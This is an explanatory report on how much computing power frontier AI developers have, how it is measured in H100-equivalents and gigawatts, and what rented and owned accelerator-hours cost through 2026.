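# The computing power of frontier AI developers: how much they have, what it costs to run, and how much research it supports

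## Accelerators, accelerator-hours and research workloads

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The largest are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Most of their work to improve a model involves running calculations on specialised chips, and the biggest developers keep hundreds of thousands to millions of chips running day and night. People in the field call this resource "compute". The amount a company has, and the share of it that does useful work, limit how many ideas its researchers can try in a year. Companies and journalists measure compute in chips, dollars, hours or gigawatts, and converting between these units takes some care.

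### What the chips do

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training and running the model both consist mainly of multiplying and adding such numbers. An accelerator can do many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI, one chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022.

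A single multiplication or addition of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A chip runs faster when it stores each number less precisely. The H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Developers have learned to make models work with less precise numbers, and Epoch AI counts this among the main reasons that chips have become faster.

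Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The usual unit is instead the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66.

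### Where the H100-equivalent misleads

Epoch AI itself calls the H100e an imperfect proxy, because it rests on speeds from a specification sheet. Its biggest omission is memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chips must read the model's weights from memory for every new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. At half a byte each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds, however many users the rack is serving. With only a few users, the arithmetic units sit idle for most of that time. Arithmetic becomes the limit only once about 870 users share the rack,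 if each sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. When Epoch AI fitted this performance model to 111 real test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. The memory figure also reflects time the chips spend passing data to one another.

Those links between chips matter, and so does the number format. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e on the 8-bit scale. It can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at a peak of about five times the H100's 8-bit speed, but the H100e figure does not include this faster mode.

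Jason Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, has built an alternative index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). It covers inference, which means running a trained model, for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. On that work a GB300, the GB200's successor, has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed, as Nexithon Technologies reported in *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Connecting the same chips in groups of 72 rather than eight gave about 1.9 times the capacity per chip. These are modelled results for particular workloads, so the exact multiples will shift with the model and the length of the requests, but it is hard to dispute that capacity has risen more than 8-bit speed. The gap also appears in total capacity.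 Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in 8-bit computing capacity.

The H100e is a tolerable measure for training, where arithmetic tends to be the main limit on performance, and for comparing fleets of similar age. It can be wrong by a factor of ten when used to estimate how many agents a fleet can run.

### From chips to gigawatts

Developers train frontier models on many chips at once, and the largest models do not fit on a single chip. Manufacturers therefore mount accelerators in servers, commonly eight at a time, or in racks such as Nvidia's NVL72, which connects 72 chips. Fast links let the chips in such a group exchange data far more quickly with each other than with chips elsewhere. A cluster is a set of servers or racks on one high-speed network, and a data centre is the building or campus that houses clusters along with their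 storage, cooling and power equipment.

Developers and their suppliers often quote the size of their computing resources as power capacity, the electrical power that a data centre can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. This is practical because the power supply and cooling limit what a site can run, and they stay in place when the owner replaces old chips. A gigawatt figure can refer either to IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows for a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.1 to 1.7.

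The amount of computing a gigawatt can power depends heavily on the chips used. The table uses Epoch AI's per-chip figures, and its last column is H100e divided by power.

| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 watts | about 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 watts | about 750 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 watts | about 1,210 |

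A gigawatt of H100s amounts to about 690,000 H100e, and a gigawatt of GB200s to 1.2 million. This difference is how OpenAI could triple its power capacity in each of 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates. The figure for a single site also depends on the unit. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus of Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that these came to 470,000 H100e and a little over 600 megawatts of IT power.

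### Whose chips, and for what

AI developers usually do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are parts of larger companies, which allocate computing power to them. Ownership figures are therefore not a reliable measure of how much computing power each developer can use. For example, Google rents some of its chips to Anthropic, and Google DeepMind cannot use those chips.

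Developers divide their compute between research and customers. Research compute is all the computing that goes into developing models, including running AI agents that work for the developer's own researchers. The rest runs finished models for paying and non-paying users. A developer that controls its chips can move them between the two uses. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's model, Claude, through their own services, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to reassign the chips behind such services to research, even where it pays for them. Including or excluding these chips can change an estimate of OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute by around 10 to 25%.

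### The main research workloads

The training run that produces a released model is the best-known use of research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe it as the last step of a long exploration that also includes running experiments at various scales, producing synthetic data and training models that outsiders never see. The main thing to know about each kind of work when planning a cluster is whether its chips need to exchange data.

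In a final training run, thousands of chips work on a single model, each taking a share of the data or a slice of the weights. After every step they must combine their results before any of them can go on, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the run, and one broken chip can halt it. Such a run needs a large block of accelerators on one fast network for weeks or months.

Small trial runs are the opposite case. A researcher changes one thing, perhaps the mix of training data or a detail of the model's design, trains a small model, and compares it with an unchanged version. Each run needs some chips close together, but separate runs don't exchange data, so a developer can spread hundreds of them over whatever machines are free. Scaling experiments lie in between. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size with the same recipe, and fit a curve to the results to predict how the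 recipe would perform at full size. The small models in the series can be trained almost anywhere, but the largest, which are the most useful for that prediction, may need a large part of a cluster.

Reinforcement learning combines both patterns. The model attempts many tasks, such as programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Chips can generate the attempts independently, but adjusting the weights requires tightly linked chips, which must then send the new weights to all the others. Most of the work is inference, so Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning uses a smaller share of the chips' arithmetic capacity than ordinary training does.

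Data generation and evaluation are easy to split across separate groups of chips. In data generation, a model writes text or solves problems to provide training material for another model. In evaluation, researchers run a model through tests. Ten thousand test questions can be divided among a hundred copies of the model in different buildings, but each copy needs enough linked chips to hold the model's weights. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, so each copy would need at least three GB200s, not counting memory for users' data.

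Coding agents are the newest large workload. An agent reads files, writes code, runs it, looks at the errors and tries again, perhaps for hours. Sessions are independent of one another, but each builds up a long record that the model must consult at every step, so memory matters even more than it does for chat. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX* that such long, many-step workloads now dominate commercial inference traffic. In a test that Nexithon Technologies describes, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran 512 coding sessions on one server with eight B300 chips, for eight hours in each configuration. Adding a shared store for the sessions' past context raised output per accelerator-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the work of reading input went on text the system had already processed. WEKA sells such storage, so the size of the gain deserves some caution.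 The chips were the same in both configurations, so a count in H100e would not show the difference.

### A thousand accelerators for a year

Chip time is rented by the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator available for one hour, whether or not it is used. A year has 8,760 hours, so 1,000 accelerators for a year are 8.76 million accelerator-hours. In late November 2026 an index of H100 rental prices stood at $3.08 an hour. At that price, renting 1,000 H100s for a year would cost about $27 million. Epoch AI estimates how many H100e a developer rents by dividing its yearly cloud bill by a typical hourly price and then by 8,760.

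How much arithmetic does the $27 million buy? Running at the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second all year, 1,000 H100s would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real jobs fall far short of that. Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, is the arithmetic that a training job needs per second, divided by the chips' peak rate. For the main phase of training, Denain and Wu assume an MFU between 15 and 35% on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower memory and links. For reinforcement learning their article gives 5 to 20% in the text and 1 to 10% in the appendix, a fair sign of how little outsiders know about it. They turn arithmetic into money with this formula:

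cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600) × price per accelerator-hour

At an MFU of 25%, the thousand chips deliver about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the year. The same rent buys more than twice as much computation at the top of Denain and Wu's MFU range for ordinary training as at the bottom.

MFU describes a job only while it is running. Goodput is the share of paid accelerator time that advances a job, after subtracting time lost to failures, restarts and waiting. (Companies that serve models to customers use the same word for the rate of requests that finish within a promised time.) If goodput were 90%, the year's useful output would drop to about 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Experiments probably have lower goodput than final runs, since Denain and Wu point out that experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

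Renters get no refund for this lost time. Cloud companies sell much of their capacity in advance. Amazon's Capacity Blocks, for example, are prepaid reservations. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a survey last updated in October 2026, lists them at $5.97 per H100-hour. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts. At the index price, a renter that leaves 1,000 reserved chips idle for one day still spends about $74,000.

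An owner saves only a little when a chip sits idle. Spread over four years, the H100's original $34,000 price comes to 97 cents an hour whether the chip is busy or idle, not counting servers, networks or buildings. Four years is roughly how long a chip stays useful at the frontier. For leading chips since 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Electricity is the main cost an owner can avoid by stopping work. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 with its share of the server and cooling uses 16 to 25 cents of electricity an hour, and an idle chip still uses part of that. Developers therefore have a strong financial reason to fill the gaps between large jobs. Evaluation and data generation suit these gaps because they can stop and start at short notice.

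## How many accelerators exist and who uses them: sales records and power disclosures

No frontier developer publishes an inventory of its accelerators, so outsiders have to estimate the number. They can estimate the world total from the revenue that chip designers report from selling accelerators, and one company's total from the power its data centres can draw, which a few developers have disclosed. Epoch AI has done most of the public work on both kinds of estimate, so most of the figures in circulation depend on its models, which have changed over time.

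### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide the large majority of AI computing capacity. Nvidia is the largest of the five, and its chips are the easiest to count because it reports its AI chip revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's comments and analysts' estimates to split this revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an average price to estimate how many were sold. It multiplies that number by the model's speed relative to the H100 to get H100 equivalents (H100e). In the January 2026 edition of its data, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025 at $43,000 each, for a total of $23 billion. Each B300 counts as 2.53 H100e, so these chips added nearly 1.4 million H100e.

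Prices are the main weakness in this estimate, since a price that is 10% too high makes the chip count about 9% too low. Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, drawing prices and other unknowns from plausible ranges, and reports the median and a 90% interval. For the B300s, the interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000. Nvidia has also disclosed total shipments of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and of Blackwell, and Epoch AI checks its model against these totals. In January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its researchers found a bug that had made prices too high. After they fixed it, the estimate for H100s and H200s exceeded what Nvidia appeared to have shipped, so they raised their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

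Estimating the number of Google's TPUs takes more guesswork. Google has used most of them itself, so estimates rely on the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* gives Broadcom's AI chip revenue in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as $16.7 billion, more than triple the figure a year earlier. But Broadcom has several customers for custom accelerators and does not announce how many TPUs of each generation it ships, so Epoch AI has to assume a profit margin and a mix of generations. When it revised both assumptions in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their computing capacity rose by 36% because the new mix included more recent chips.

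Estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain. Until March 2026, Epoch AI put the number of Trainium2 chips at about 2.5 million, based on the size of Project Rainier. After Amazon disclosed volumes, Epoch lowered its estimate to 1.4 million. The revision removed roughly 0.7 million H100e, a large error for one company's chips but less than 4% of the world total.

The total covers chips that designers have delivered, but not Nvidia's unsold inventory or the products of smaller designers. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, though this has little effect on the total while the last two years of sales make up most of it.

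### Growth, and the wait between sale and use

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold computing capacity equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of that total. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales since the start of 2022 and estimated that the capacity sold per quarter grows by a factor of 3.3 a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling about every seven months.

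In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when developers rushed to buy the new H100, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means they now double every nine months. The 2.5-fold rate is therefore a better basis for projections from today than the 3.3-fold average. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had begun to ship Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

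A chip that Nvidia has sold isn't necessarily running yet. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the servers must then be built, shipped and installed. Even a short delay greatly affects the estimate of operating chips because the stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of that year if the lag between sale and operation is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

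There is little direct evidence on the lag before chips are put to use. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it had cut this to weeks. New chip generations can cause longer delays. In early 2025, many GB200 racks reportedly stood unused for months after delivery because of overheating.

### Turning OpenAI's gigawatts into chips

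OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its own capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. Converting these figures into a number of chips requires knowing what kind of power OpenAI meant, which chips it was using, and how much power each chip needs.

Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that OpenAI's disclosure referred to IT power rather than facility power. If it referred to facility power, the fleet at the end of 2025 would be just over a million H100e, which Epoch AI finds surprisingly low. After allowing for rounding and errors in the disclosure, Epoch AI estimates a median of 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

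OpenAI has not said which chips it rents. It relies mainly on Nvidia and tends to sign long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added in a given year resembles the mix Nvidia sold that year, adjusted for the time it takes to install them. In a made-up example from the method's documentation, OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s, at 1,500 watts each, and a million older A100s, at 1,000 watts each. H100s account for 60% of the power needed to run all these chips, so OpenAI is assumed to have added 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 megawatts of A100s, or 40,000 chips of each kind.

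The power per chip is the power of a typical server divided by the number of accelerators in it, plus about 14% for other computing equipment. For an H100, that is 1,275 watts, or 1,453 watts with the other equipment included. Dividing the megawatts by these figures and adding up the results gives 1.74 million H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts works out to about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. This is between the H100's 1.45 and the GB200's 0.83 because the modelled fleet has about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells. The figure will fall as newer chips make up more of the fleet, so applying it to a 2026 or 2027 announcement will underestimate the number of H100e.

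Epoch AI also estimates the same number from spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending rose throughout, the yearly total understates the rate in December, so Epoch AI fits a growth curve to both years to estimate the rate at the end of 2025. At typical rental prices, that rate pays for 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The two methods use different inputs (OpenAI's own chart for power, press reports for spending), so the gap of only 6% supports the estimate, though some luck is probably involved given how wide the intervals are. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000.

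### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five developers that Epoch AI believes have the most computing capacity. The estimates cover research, training and inference together. The last column shows what each estimate starts from, which explains most of the difference in interval width.

| Developer | H100e, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval | Starting point |
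|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Two large, well-documented sites |

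The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Because a company has reasons to play down a rival, Epoch AI widened the interval around its estimate and looked for other evidence. Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, on top of the chips it rents elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible. The spending reports fit less well. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, while the memo implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power. Perhaps much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or perhaps its Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent. The exact mix of chips hardly affects the estimate. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%.

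The estimate for Google DeepMind starts with all of Google, which owned about 5 million H100e. After allowing for the installation lag, an estimated 3.4 million were in operation. Alphabet's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes businesses' paid use of Gemini, DeepMind's main model, while the other half includes advertising systems unrelated to DeepMind. Epoch AI's educated guess is that DeepMind's work takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which averages to 46%, or 1.6 million H100e.

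Company accounts offer a weak check on these estimates. In 2025 Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of spending on "Alphabet-level activities", most of it shared AI research. OpenAI's research and development cost about $19 billion that year. Since Google pays far less for an hour on a TPU than OpenAI pays for an hour on a rented Nvidia chip, DeepMind could have had at least as much research compute as OpenAI. But nobody outside Alphabet knows how much of the $16.8 billion went to chips and how much to salaries.

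The share of Meta's computing power that goes to its AI lab is even harder to estimate. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, but it used many of them to select posts and advertisements for its social networks, and it does not publish the split. Epoch AI puts the lab's share between 33% and 80%, an estimate it calls "pretty rough".

SpaceXAI's interval is the narrowest because nearly all its chips were in two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX has disclosed many of the details. The remaining uncertainty is about when some chips began running. Epoch AI assigns a one-in-three chance that part of a second block of chips at Colossus 2 was already running in December. Its documentation gives a median of 635,000, slightly higher than the table's.

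It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025, though SpaceXAI's fifth place is much more certain. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap, and OpenAI's figure comes from power while DeepMind's comes mostly from TPU sales and a guessed share, so one could easily be too high while the other is too low. Overlapping intervals do not always leave the order in doubt, because some errors affect several estimates at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that an error in the count of Nvidia chips shifts every Nvidia customer's estimate in the same direction and may leave their order unchanged.

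### Owners, users and everybody else

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI put their share at 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so the cloud companies' totals already include them, and adding the developers' figures to the owners' would count the same chips twice.

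The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, 16 million H100e are in operation, and the five developers account for 38% of that. If the lag is two quarters, 12 million are in operation and the share rises to 51%. But a longer lag would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta. Lowering the estimates for DeepMind and Meta to match reduces the total to about 5.6 million, or 47%. The best guess is therefore that the five developers account for somewhat under half of the computing power in operation, though their share could be slightly over half.

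The rest includes chips that Google Cloud rents to thousands of other firms and chips that run recommendation systems at Google and Meta, which take a large part of what those two companies own. Epoch AI lists smaller language-model developers, companies that run openly downloadable models, and AI for images, biology and robotics as other likely users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and production data to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China, including chips that China made itself, and 72% in the United States.

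OpenAI and Anthropic have been taking a growing share of the world's AI computing power. In 2025 the world's stock tripled, while the median estimates rose about 4.5-fold for OpenAI and 5.7-fold for Anthropic. At the end of 2025 they could still grow faster than the supply of chips by renting capacity that would otherwise have gone to someone else, but they can't do so forever.

### Available capacity and actual use

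All these estimates measure capacity that a developer could use, and Epoch AI does not model how much of it is idle. The large AI data centres it tracks typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. But power draw is only loosely related to useful work, since a chip also draws power while it waits for data or repeats a failed job. One would need the operators' own logs to learn how much of the time is productive.

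Sales records and power figures also can't be used to separate research from serving customers, because the same chips do both. Epoch AI says, based on reported spending, that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and inference. If that split still held in December, about 870,000 H100e of OpenAI's year-end fleet would have gone to research. For DeepMind and Meta, outsiders must guess the lab's share of the parent company's chips before they can estimate how much of that share went to research.

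### Large sites, and capacity in 2026

Large data centres are hard to hide, and since 2025 they have been a third source of evidence. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems, but these made up only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Epoch AI's newer database uses satellite images, building permits and company statements to estimate the power and computing capacity of each site. By September 2026, it included 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The remaining chips are in smaller or less conspicuous buildings, or in ones that Epoch AI has not yet examined, so adding up the sites gives a minimum for the world's total and often for a single developer's.

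The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten. Capacity has grown faster because chips have become more efficient. Colossus 1 took the capacity record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e. By late May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had reached about 760,000, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass 1.1 million in July, more than the median estimate for all of Meta Superintelligence Labs seven months earlier. Four planned sites would each reach 2.0 to 3.7 million H100e, with target dates from October 2027 to January 2028, though owners' schedules can slip.

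The December 2025 ranking of developers is already out of date. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. It then agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably another 280,000 H100e, to Google from October. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two Colossus sites by the middle of the year, but Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI could use only about 1.1 million of them, even before the Google rental began.

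Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much computing power it will have at the end of 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI cites some outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If all the hardware OpenAI added in 2026 were as efficient as a GB200, 5 to 6 gigawatts would give it about 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e, three to four times what it had a year earlier.

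The forecast looks harder to reach for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the company's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. If it pays between $1.50 and $3 per H100e-hour, a range meant to cover both old contracts and this year's higher prices, it could rent 1.5 to 3.0 million H100e at that rate. Five gigawatts would power 4.3 million at the efficiency of its 2025 fleet. Anthropic could still reach 5 gigawatts with cheap TPUs and a very large fourth quarter, but a somewhat lower total seems more likely.

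### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, came with a forecast of the world's computing capacity. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that capacity would grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean got this rate by multiplying a 1.35-times yearly gain in chip efficiency, in line with the historical trend, by a 1.65-times yearly increase in the chip area produced. He expected production to depend on two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Capacity in both would double yearly, but chips would also become harder to manufacture, which would reduce the growth in chip area by a factor of 1.2.

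| End of year | Dean's forecast, cumulative H100e | Epoch AI's estimate of H100e sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million, if sales grow 2.5-fold |
| 2027 | 100 million | not yet known |

The 2024 estimate follows from the tripling of the stock in 2025. The 2026 figure is an extrapolation that multiplies the about 13 million H100e sold in 2025 by 2.5 and adds the result to the 20 million. Recent shipments make it plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone delivered TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

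So the stock of chips started lower than Dean thought and grew faster. If it reaches 53 million at the end of 2026, it needs to grow by a factor of only 1.9 in 2027 to meet the forecast of 100 million. At the recent pace it would pass 100 million in the autumn of 2027. However, these figures count chips sold. If Dean's "available" means chips in operation, the forecast for 2025 was too high, by 2 million H100e if chips start running one quarter after they are sold and by 6 million if they take two quarters.

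Dean's predictions for individual companies were less accurate. Dean predicted that in 2025 Google would gain 2.2 million H100e and xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, would gain 1.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that Google gained about 3.6 million and SpaceXAI little more than 400,000. The prediction that leading developers would take a growing share of the world's compute has held up better. Dean expected the largest to have 15 to 20% of it by the end of 2027, drawing around 10 gigawatts. OpenAI already used 10 to 15% of the operating stock at the end of 2025, and it internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027.

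## What an accelerator-hour costs to rent or to own

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their accelerators, so the hourly price determines how many they can afford. That price is hard to estimate, since sellers in October 2026 listed an H100 at anywhere from about $2 to more than $12 an hour. An owner's cost is easier to estimate because most of it is the purchase price spread over the chip's working life, though nobody knows in advance how long the chip will last.

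### One chip, many prices

Cloud companies rent out the same chip on different terms. An on-demand customer can start and stop at will and pays the full hourly rate. Interruptible capacity, also called spot capacity, is cheaper because the seller can take it back at short notice. Under a contract, the customer promises to pay for every hour of a fixed period, usually at a lower rate. When IntuitionLabs checked list prices in October 2026, an eight-chip H100 machine on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in the eastern United States cost $12.29 per chip-hour on demand, about $5.40 with a three-year reservation and $2.27 as spot capacity.

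Neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, usually charge less than hyperscalers such as Amazon and Google. The neoclouds Lambda and Nebius listed the H100 at $3.99 and $4.50 an hour on demand, while Amazon charged $6.88 and Google $11.06.

Frontier developers mostly buy in a part of the market that has no price list, where buyer and seller negotiate in private. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that also brokers some rentals, divides the market by length of contract. Rentals of under three months are often a cloud company's leftover capacity. Smaller AI companies tend to sign for one to three years. The big AI labs dominate deals of four or five years, for clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts or more, and often choose the network and storage themselves.

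### H100 rents since 2023

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about contract prices every month. It also publishes a composite index, which averages prices from many sellers and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds. The table gives selected figures from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, in dollars per H100-hour. The ranges exclude the cheapest quarter and the most expensive quarter of prices.

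| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

The middle of the one-year range fell from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. Cloud companies had plenty of chips by then and competed to rent them out before Blackwell arrived. The one-year rate then rose almost 40%, to $2.35, by March 2026, though most people in the market had expected it to keep falling. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from coding agents and image and video generation, and to a jump in memory prices that made new servers so expensive that some operators postponed buying them.

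The composite index hardly moved during this rise. Cloud companies typically keep on-demand prices fixed for months, so when demand grows, capacity sells out before prices rise. On-demand H100s were sold out from February 2026, so customers who didn't already have one couldn't rent one at the posted price.

The H100 rent of $3.08 an hour in late November 2026 is 31% above March's one-year rate, but it comes from a different index. The choice of measure alone can produce a similar gap. In March, the composite was 45 cents above the one-year contract. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a $2.74 index of completed rentals at neoclouds with a median advertised price of $3.53.

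Price changes at a single seller show the direction more reliably. Between August and October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, Amazon raised its prepaid H100 rate by 15%, from $5.19 to $5.97, and Runpod raised its standard H100 rate by 21%, from $3.29 to $3.99. Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. H100 rents clearly rose during 2026, and by autumn the four-year-old chip rented for more than it had a year earlier, but the size of the rise after March is much less certain.

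### Why the B200 indexes disagree

Four price indexes for the B200, an Nvidia Blackwell chip, ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour in early December 2026, with the highest 35% above the lowest. At least four firms publish B200 prices, and their methods differ enough to explain a gap of that size.

Silicon Data covers only on-demand rents at neoclouds, according to *The new currency for the AI economy* by CME Group, which plans to base futures on Silicon Data's indexes. SemiAnalysis includes the hyperscalers and gives them the most weight. Its survey of contract prices covers only the H100 so far, so its B200 index relies on prices collected from sellers and marketplaces. Markets Media's *ICE Ornn to Offer GPU Compute Futures* reports that Ornn uses only completed transactions. Platts, the commodity-price service of S&P Global, began publishing daily US prices on 1 December. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標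 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that Platts covers four Nvidia chips and assesses on-demand and interruptible capacity separately.

In a shortage, transaction prices can exceed advertised prices, because list prices lag behind what buyers will pay. Transactions were cheaper than advertised prices for the H100 in October, but the B200 was $9.07 an hour on Ornn's transaction index on 23 November, above the whole range of early December. In early 2026 some customers were paying $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon, while SemiAnalysis's composite price for the chip was only $3.68 that spring.

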